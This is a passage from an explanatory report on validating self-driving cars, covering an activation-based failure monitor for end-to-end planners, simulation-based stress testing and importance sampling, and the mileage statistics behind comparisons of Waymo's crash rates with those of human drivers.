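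### A monitor inside the planner

The Structured Representation Probe (SRP) predicts failures from a planner's activations, without using language. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attached it to three end-to-end planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, without altering them. These planners keep their activations in groups called tokens. Actor tokens represent other road users, ego tokens represent the car's own motion and plan, and map tokens represent lanes and road edges.

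SRP calculates a risk value for each token x, with separate weights for each source s (actor, ego or map):

ℓ = wₛ·x + bₛ

It then combines the values of all N tokens into one score r between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if r passes a threshold:

g = τ log((1/N) Σ e^(ℓ/τ))

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

This pooling formula gives a result between the average and the maximum. Suppose a street scene has 50 tokens, 49 of them with a harmless ℓ of −3 and one, for a car pulling out, with an ℓ of 4. Averaging would give an r of 0.05, nearly hiding the danger. Taking the maximum would give 0.98, but every alarm would then depend on a single token. With τ set to 1, the value Liang and colleagues use, the formula gives 0.53. Dividing by N stops the score from rising just because a scene has more tokens.

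To train and test SRP, the researchers ran each planner on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive, using 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. They counted a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route as a failure, and marked every frame in the two seconds (40 steps) before a failure as a positive example. They also trained SRP to predict collisions with moving objects, collisions with stationary objects and rule violations separately, which improved the general score. The probe has at most about 2,300 weights and adds less than 3% to the planner's running time.

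Temporal consistency, the strongest of the simpler monitors, measures how much the car's recent plans and controls have changed from one step to the next, without using activations. Liang and colleagues compared it with SRP by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random frame from just before a failure gets a higher score than a random frame from normal driving. On DriveTransformer, the ROC-AUC was 0.833 for SRP and 0.715 for temporal consistency.

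Despite that advantage, the two methods detected nearly the same number of failures. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of normal frames, SRP gave a warning before 49.7% of failures (its event recall) and temporal consistency before 50.5%. Only the first failure on each route counts, so the 44 test routes include at most 44 failures, and the difference between the methods is less than one failure.

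Liang and colleagues chose those thresholds using the test routes, which is impossible for a route the car has not yet driven. They also reported results with thresholds fixed beforehand on routes reserved for choosing settings. The last column below is the average warning time divided by the share of failures detected, because the published average counts a missed failure as zero seconds.

| Planner and monitor | False-alarm frames | Failures detected | Average warning | Average when detected |
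|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer, temporal consistency | 4.3% | 60.1% | 0.71 s | 1.2 s |
| DriveTransformer, SRP | 5.2% | 43.7% | 0.62 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD, temporal consistency | 4.8% | 55.7% | 0.73 s | 1.3 s |
| UniAD, SRP | 5.7% | 76.5% | 1.16 s | 1.5 s |
| VAD, temporal consistency | 4.4% | 69.8% | 1.07 s | 1.5 s |
| VAD, SRP | 5.8% | 81.2% | 1.40 s | 1.7 s |

On DriveTransformer, the simpler monitor detected more failures than SRP and raised fewer false alarms. SRP detected more failures on the other two planners, but with slightly more false alarms.

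Even these figures are hard to interpret, because a single flagged frame in the two seconds before a failure counts as a detection. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of the 40 frames in that window 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), with an average warning of about 1.2 seconds. That would beat both real monitors on DriveTransformer. With the fixed thresholds, SRP flagged 26% of the frames before failures and temporal consistency flagged 13%, so some of temporal consistency's extra detections may come from its alarms being more scattered. A fair comparison would also need the number of separate alarms.

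The activations may also contribute less than the ROC-AUC comparison suggests. When Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on the signals behind temporal consistency, the ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer rose from 0.715 to 0.791, close to the 0.793 that SRP scored when trained without the separate failure types.

### How often would it cry wolf?

The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so a false-positive rate of 5% means an average of one false-alarm frame per second of normal driving. These frames tend to come in clusters. There would be 36 false alarms an hour if each cluster lasted five seconds, or 180 if each lasted one second.

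False alarms would be a more serious problem in a car that drives much better than the simulated planners, which fail often. If the car failed once in 1,000 hours and the monitor detected half of its failures, 36 false alarms an hour would amount to 72,000 for each correct one.

Waiting for the alarm to persist can reduce false alarms. When Yu and colleagues required two consecutive flags from one version of their monitor, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches it found fell from 88% to 60%.

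### What a car can do with a second's warning

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle, takes 0.3 seconds to respond to an alarm and then brakes at 7 m/s², the limit Uber set in Tempe. The warning times below are roughly SRP's averages on DriveTransformer, one for all failures, with misses counted as zero, and one for only the failures it detected.

| Speed | Impact speed with 0.7 s of warning | Impact speed with 1.4 s of warning |
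|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 23 mph | Stops in time |
| 45 mph | 38 mph | 22 mph |

With less than a second of warning, automatic braking can make a crash less severe but will rarely prevent it. A safety driver could do even less, because an attentive person usually needs about a second to start braking.

Hard braking is also a poor response to an alarm that is usually false, because it can cause rear-end collisions like those involving Zoox's cars. Gentle braking is safer, but slowing at 1 m/s² for the 1.4 seconds available takes only 3 mph off the car's speed. SRP's score also doesn't indicate which way to steer, so the car would need a second planner that didn't make the same mistake as the first. Liang and colleagues tested the warnings but didn't test any response to them.

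Earlier researchers aimed to give a human driver more time to take over. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), trained a network to predict from camera images how difficult a scene would be for a particular driving model. Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used recordings from test cars whose drivers had taken over. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (2020) reports that their method predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with about 85% accuracy.

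At 30 mph, a car travels 94 metres in seven seconds, which is enough time for a driver to look up and take the wheel, or for the car to slow down gently before a junction. But predicting a takeover is different from predicting a driving failure. A busy junction makes a takeover more likely and is visible from far away, whereas the mistake that leads to a collision may not occur until the last two seconds. Drivers also take over when nothing would have gone wrong. An accuracy figure also doesn't give the number of false alarms per hour, which depends on how rare takeovers are in ordinary driving.

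A monitor with many false alarms is easier to use after the drive, when its alarms can't cause needless braking. The car can save the recording around each alarm for an engineer to review. At their most sensitive setting, the language-model monitors that Yu and colleagues tested found at least 88% of the mismatches, and between 30% and 46% of their alarms were correct. Those alarms are too often wrong to trigger braking, but they are accurate enough to help an engineer choose which minutes of a long drive to examine.

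## How much can simulation find before the road does?

One second of warning is rarely enough to prevent a crash, so developers try to find failures before the car reaches the road. In a simulator, they can repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times, changing one detail each time, without hurting anyone. The lessons they draw from a simulated crash depend on how they searched for it.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Let x be everything that happens around the car in one run, such as how a pedestrian walks, and let f(x) be how likely x is in real traffic.

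| Task | What the tester looks for | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the car fail | Whether there is something to repair |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The failing x with the highest f(x) | What to repair first |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of every failing x | Whether the car is safe enough |

If a simulated pedestrian runs backwards into the side of the car, the tester has found a failure but learned almost nothing about how often the car will hit someone. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the probability of failure can also find individual failures and identify the most likely one, because the calculation collects failures along with their likelihoods. However, estimating the probability usually needs more simulation runs than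 either of the other two tasks.

### Searching for any failure

Most runs in a random search are uneventful. A guided search scores each run by how close it came to a failure, often using the smallest gap between the car and another road user. If that gap is 4 metres when a pedestrian sets off after 3 seconds, and 1 metre when the pedestrian sets off after 3.5 seconds, the search tries more start times near 3.5 seconds.

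*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a guided search to test version 7.0 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner is conventional code that sorts traffic situations into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. The researchers identified 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code and could test 30 of them. They combined these with 32 ways a nearby vehicle might move, which gave 712 starting scenarios. SafePlanner changes the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, runs each version, and builds the next round from the most promising ones. Its score combines the gap between the vehicles with how far the car strays from the centre and direction of its lane.

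In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced to 15 causes. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination or failed to complete an emergency stop or pull-over. The 520 make up 2.5% of the tests, but this rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving because SafePlanner deliberately searched for failures.

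Some of the causes were very specific. Apollo would change lanes only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart, and on one test road they were 3.88 metres apart. The car never reached the lane it needed and gave no warning that it couldn't. In another case, Apollo placed an imaginary wall at a stop sign to make the car wait. The car replanned its route after its nose had crossed the line, and the software switched to ordinary lane following. Only the stop-sign routine could remove the wall, so the car stayed there.

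The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared with no apparent side effects in later tests. Most of the others would require changes to the path-optimisation algorithm or new functions, which are harder to add without breaking something else.

In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct bugs and SafePlanner found ten. Removing either the scenario design or the guided search reduced SafePlanner's total to seven. These counts are small enough for luck to matter, but random testing found nothing new after the third hour.

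Each scenario contained only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, so the tests couldn't show how Apollo treats pedestrians. An end-to-end network has no list of scenes in its code, so testers could still use a guided search on it, but they would have to choose the starting scenarios some other way.

### Finding the failure most likely to happen

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that requires the least unusual behaviour from everyone else. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph.

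At each step, a learning program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings are. The simulator moves everyone forward, then reports whether the car has hit the pedestrian and how unusual the choices were. The program receives a reward R:

- R = 0 if there is a collision
- R = −log(1 + M) for each step without one
- R = −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance to the pedestrian) if the run ends without a collision

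M measures how far the program's choices are from normal behaviour. If only one quantity varies, M is the number of standard deviations from normal, so a choice three standard deviations away gets a penalty of about 1.4. The final penalty is so large that any collision scores higher than no collision, and the distance term rewards near misses while the program is still learning. The smaller penalties then push the program towards collisions that need less unusual behaviour.

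In one of the three scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the road at an almost steady pace and the car hit her, with a total penalty of only 1.7. The driving program ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, and Koren and colleagues suggest extending its view beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian for the other two collisions, so those two scenarios left the car's designer nothing to repair.

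They also compared two learning methods, a neural network and a tree search, and state that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. In their results, this was true for two scenarios (0.16% and 0.06%), but the network needed 43% as many in the scenario that exposed the real flaw.

This method often finds unavoidable crashes, and it tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, built knowledge about driving into the search and found a wider range of failures. Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. This could help developers check a repair by searching for situations that the old software handled and the new software doesn't.

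The failure that the method identifies as "most likely" depends on how realistic f(x) is. In the crosswalk study, the simulated pedestrians normally kept walking in the same direction whatever the car did. Real pedestrians often look up and stop, so the most likely failure in the simulator may be uncommon on a street.

### How many runs does a failure rate need?

Suppose the car fails in a fraction p of ordinary runs. The simplest way to estimate p is to simulate N random runs and count the failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the relative error ε of that estimate as roughly

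ε ≈ √((1 − p) / (Np)), so for small p, N ≈ 1 / (pε²)

For a 10% error, N is 100/p, enough runs to produce about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, N is 100 million, and the estimate will still be off by more than 10% about one time in three. At ten seconds each, the runs would take one computer 32 years in real time, or 1,000 computers 12 days. A large company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the runs for every new version of the software.

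Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If g(x) is the probability of x in the altered simulator, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the car fails in run i and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio f/g is the run's weight.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one run in 100,000, and the car hits her in 10% of those runs, so the collision probability p is one in a million. The tester now makes her step out in half of all runs, and gives each run where she does a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 runs she steps out about 1,000 times and the car hits her about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, again one in a million. The relative error is about 10%, and ordinary random sampling would need 50,000 times as many runs to match it.

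*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that the estimate is right on average only if g(x) is above zero wherever the car could crash. In practice, that isn't enough. If the car also steers into a parked lorry for no apparent reason in one run in a million, the 2,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and the results won't show the error.

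Real traffic has hundreds of details that testers could make more dangerous, but they rarely know which ones matter. O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to find them. It simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the simulator's settings towards them and repeats. It then draws a fresh batch with the final settings and applies the weights. On a simulated motorway with five other cars, the learned settings boxed the car in and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common.

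Importance sampling saves fewer runs once those used to learn its settings are counted. For a network that drove without cameras, 100,000 importance-sampled runs put the rate of one dangerous event at 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, compared with 20 ± 14.1 from 100,000 ordinary runs. But learning the settings had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 ordinary runs would have cut the error to about 4.5 per million. For a network that drove with cameras, learning the settings took only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling still did better than ordinary sampling with those runs included.

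### When the model of traffic is wrong

The weights contain f(x), so an error in the traffic model also affects the estimate. If pedestrians step out once in 10,000 runs but the model's rate is once in 100,000, every weight in the example is ten times too small, and so is the estimate. More runs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

The simulated crash rate depends on the shape of the distribution used to model driver behaviour, as well as its average. Simulations in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) drew each vehicle's acceleration from such a distribution. A bell curve produced significantly too few crashes, while a curve that allows more extreme behaviour produced a rate that didn't differ significantly from the reference rate.

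Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes, so a simulator that copies them may model crashes poorly even if it models everyday driving well. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. It then adjusts the probability of each kind of human error until the mix of simulated crashes resembles real crash statistics. Those statistics mostly describe crashes between human drivers, though, and people may drive differently behind a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly.

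Liu and colleagues' test uses importance sampling at every time step. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so it can easily become very large. In a one-minute run with ten steps a second, a ratio of 1.01 at each step gives a weight of about 390. Liu and colleagues limit this growth by altering only one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when it could cause a crash.

Liu and colleagues identify those moments using a model of a human driver in place of the self-driving car, because the test treats the car's software as a black box. This works well for dangers that humans and self-driving cars share. But if the car would fail where a human would have no trouble, the method may not make that moment more common. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour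 beforehand. This speed-up may miss crashes like some of these.

### What the driving software receives

A simulator also has to give the software something to perceive. There are four common ways to do this:

| Kind of simulation | Input to the driving software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | Recorded sensor data | Other road users don't react |
| Rendered sensor data | Images and lidar echoes from a graphics program | Slow, and may not look real to a network |
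| Perception error model | A list of objects with errors added | Can't test the detection network |
| Learned video simulator | Video from a neural network | May show things that couldn't happen |

Replayed logs contain real light, dirt and sensor noise. They work well for checking whether new software would have detected a pedestrian sooner, which is how Uber used the Tempe recording. But once the car brakes or steers differently than it did on the original drive, the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would have picked up.

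Rendering solves that problem but takes a lot of computation. In the motorway study, runs with camera images were about 15 times slower than runs without them. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also describes physics-based sensor simulation as computationally demanding and proposes perception error models instead.

A perception error model takes the simulator's true list of objects and removes, moves or mislabels some of them. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) builds such models from Apollo and from nuScenes, with errors that depend on where an object is, how much of it is hidden and what happened in the previous frames. It then compares camera, lidar and combined systems in a simulator.

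A model of detector errors needs to capture how errors carry over from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is about 4%. When misses persist like this, a model that treats them as independent makes the planner look much safer than it is. Even a good error model can only reproduce the kinds of error in its data. It is also of little use for an end-to-end network that doesn't take a list of objects as input.

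Learned simulators can produce varied scenes without anyone building them by hand. Waymo checks its fixes in one that shares an underlying model with its driving software. If that model learned little about people pushing bicycles at night, the driving software may not recognise them, and the simulator may rarely generate them.

### Generating new training data from failures

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a video generator to repair an end-to-end driving model. It starts with recorded scenes in which the model's planned path would hit something. For each scene, GPT-4o classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, and describes training data that would help. The system finds existing scenes that fit the description, and a generator called DriveSora creates new six-camera videos with the same layouts. The driving model then trains on these videos. The system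 repeats the cycle three times.

On nuScenes, the share of UniAD's plans that hit something fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Retrieving similar scenes from the existing data instead of generating new ones reduced it only to 0.28%, so the improvement probably didn't come just from training on more scenes of the same kind. For VAD, the rate fell from 0.22% to 0.20%.

As their main result, Ma and colleagues report correcting 62.5% of failures, but failures in their case study fell from 22 to 14, or by 36%. In the last round, 10 of the previous 16 failures remained and 4 new ones appeared. Since 10 is 62.5% of 16, the reported figure appears to be the share of failures that the system did not correct. The paper also reports a 27% reduction in collisions on a private dataset from the carmaker Li Auto. The published table for that dataset contains no collision rate, but the average distance from the recorded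 path did fall by 27%, from 0.85 to 0.62 metres.

The explanations that guide the process can also be wrong. In one rainy scene, both the human experts and GPT-4o blamed the failure on a slippery road. But the failure was that a planned path crossed another object in a recording. No car drove that path, so grip can't have caused the failure. The extra rainy videos might still help, for example by training the network to detect objects in rain.

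DriveSora takes about four seconds to generate an example, so Ma and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use. To judge its realism, they ran a detector on its videos. The detector scored 36.6, compared with 35.8 on videos from the next-best generator. The comparison includes no score for real videos, so it doesn't show how close any generator comes to reality.

### Do simulated failures happen on real roads?

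The simulator itself may cause a simulated failure. In two of the SafePlanner tests, Apollo hit a stopped vehicle that it hadn't reliably detected until it was about 20 metres away. On a real road, Apollo might have detected the vehicle much earlier, or later. The planner's response is more likely to be a real fault. It prioritized a comfortable path and didn't brake as hard as it could, which would be dangerous whenever a detection came late. Checking whether the lane-change bug could occur on real roads doesn't require a test drive, because Baidu could search its maps for neighbouring lanes whose centres are more than 3.8 metres apart.

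Simulated people are another source of false results. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave, how they move and how often different scenes occur. Its simulator looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should make the simulated crashes more believable, though it can't supply crashes that only self-driving cars would have.

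One of the few comparisons between simulation and physical tests concerns the Tempe crash. Thatcham Research's track tests broadly agreed with Volvo's simulations of its factory braking system, but the comparison covers only one situation and a fairly simple system.

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed a broader programme for both simulation and field tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results from both for an open-source Level 4 system. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), included drives at Mcity, the university's test track.

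Liu and colleagues simplified the tests to make simulated cases easier to reproduce on a track. When another car cuts in, for example, it keeps a constant speed and doesn't react to the car under test. The gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move over then define the whole situation. This leaves out how drivers in real traffic react to each other. They also assume that a car that passes one test will probably pass similar ones, with harder tests covering a smaller range. That's reasonable for a car with smooth, predictable responses, but the assumption needs checking for each system because a neural network can behave differently after a small change in its input.

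In the crosswalk simulator, the same choices always lead to the same result. On a track, if the dummy starts 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 25 mph will be 2.2 metres farther along, which may turn a collision into a near miss. Testers therefore need to repeat each case. Even if a failure found in simulation doesn't occur in ten track attempts, its true rate on the track could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence).

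On the track, testers should also repeat some of the simulated tests that the car passed. Repeating only the failed ones can expose false alarms, but it can't reveal a danger that the simulator left out.

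## How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safe?

Even a good simulator can't show how often a car will crash in real traffic. To measure that, analysts count crashes over a known number of road miles, then compare the rate with that of human drivers. Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because Americans drive nearly 100 million miles per death.

### What a clean record can show

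Suppose a fleet has λ deaths per mile on average, and every mile carries the same small, independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A self-driving fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the human rate. The US rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit on its true rate down to 1.02. Matching the 2025 rate of 1.10 (NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026)) would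 require 272 million.

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet then had 55 cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

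Waymo says its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by the end of 2025. At that rate, they can cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but they do so after release, with paying passengers. A company with a new system and a small test fleet still faces the problem that Kalra and Paddock described.

One death raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need 465 million miles instead of 294 million. Two deaths raise the requirement to about 617 million.

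### Why an improvement is harder to show than parity

A fleet would have to drive 294 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. To show that its death rate is at least 80% lower than theirs, it would have to drive five times as far, or about 1.5 billion miles, without a death.

A fleet that is only slightly safer than people will have deaths, so analysts have to compare its count with the number expected from human drivers. Let H be the human rate and (1 − A)H the fleet's true rate, so that A is the improvement. Over n miles, the fleet will have AnH fewer deaths on average, but its count will vary by chance by about √((1 − A)nH). For 95% confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 times that variation:

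AnH ≥ 1.645 √((1 − A)nH), so n ≥ 1.645² (1 − A) / (A²H)

Since the improvement, A, is squared in the denominator, halving it more than quadruples the miles needed. For a 20% improvement on the 2013 rate, n is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would have 54 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 43, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

The test would still fail about half the time by chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that raising the chance of success to 80% would take 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement and 215 billion for a 5% improvement. At the 2026 death rate, showing a 20% improvement would take about 12 billion miles, or 58 years of driving at 4 million miles a week.

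Large improvements are much easier to detect. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, it would have an 87% chance of driving 617 million miles with no more than two deaths. That result would be enough to show that the fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate.

### Waymo's results for injuries

Injuries are common enough to give useful results sooner. Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

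| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. They also imply roughly 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even if the count of three was low by chance, the top of its 95% range is about nine, which is still 85% below the human benchmark.

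The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The front-to-rear total combines crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind, so the total by itself doesn't show whether needless braking is a cause.

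Two peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers use the same approach. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles.

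### How the human benchmark works

Waymo knows how often its cars crash, so most of the uncertainty is in the crash rate of human drivers. Its researchers estimate that rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Crash rates differ within a city, so they weight each district by how much Waymo drives there.

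They then adjust the human benchmark for unreported crashes. Waymo must report every alleged injury, but NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. They therefore divide the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction uses a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

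A comparison must also count vehicles consistently. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's rate counts each Waymo car in a crash, so the human rate has to count each car too. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make Waymo look considerably worse than it is.

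Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving remain. For example, the mileage data don't include the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison is probably slightly unfair to Waymo.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, compared the crash rates by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

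The overall result supports Waymo's, but the results by city differ:

| Area | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Injury crashes, IIHS | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | Too few miles | 3% more (2 crashes) |

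San Francisco is Waymo's best city in this table by Waymo's own analysis, but in the last column it is the worst of the cities with a usable sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the IIHS data support this. In San Francisco, 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Police in San Francisco probably record fewer of the minor crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

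The two human benchmarks for injury crashes in San Francisco also differ widely, at 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. IIHS used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is better in principle, but its result depends heavily on the weights. The difference between the benchmarks is much larger than the statistical margins of error, which cover only random variation in the crash counts.

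In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. These results give little sign that erratic braking causes Waymo's cars to be hit from behind more often than cars driven by people.

### Deaths, empty cars and the average driver

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of having none.

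At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's most serious crashes had been fatal, that would be weak evidence that its rate is lower, since a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

Injury figures can make driverless taxis look safer than they are, because the taxis often travel empty, with no occupants to injure. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect across all US operators. Among driverless crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

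Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This suggests that most of the reduction in injuries comes from fewer serious collisions.

A more basic criticism is that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA calls it "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo has a stricter standard, a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but uses it only in simulated conflicts. Nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate for such driving to compare with.

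Insurance data allow a somewhat firmer comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. It had 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer cars evidently explain little of the difference. The figures come from a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, so they aren't fully independent.

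### What other companies' data can show

US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so a comparable crash rate can't be calculated for Waymo's competitors, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS study found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars, but nobody can tell whether that is a good or bad record without knowing how far the cars drove.

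*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) combines crash reports with the industry's own mileage estimates to calculate a rate for all US operators of about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The apparent improvement is hard to trust because part of the 2025 mileage is extrapolated, and because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025. The figures also include bumps that no human driver would report, so they can't be compared with human crash rates.

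Jang compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often. The ratio was similar with Waymo excluded, but it was based on very few crashes. This kind of comparison can show how a fleet tends to crash, but not whether it crashes more often than human drivers do.

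Researchers can easily get even the mix of crashes wrong, because companies fill in federal crash reports differently. In the field for the type of driver, Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

### What an average can hide

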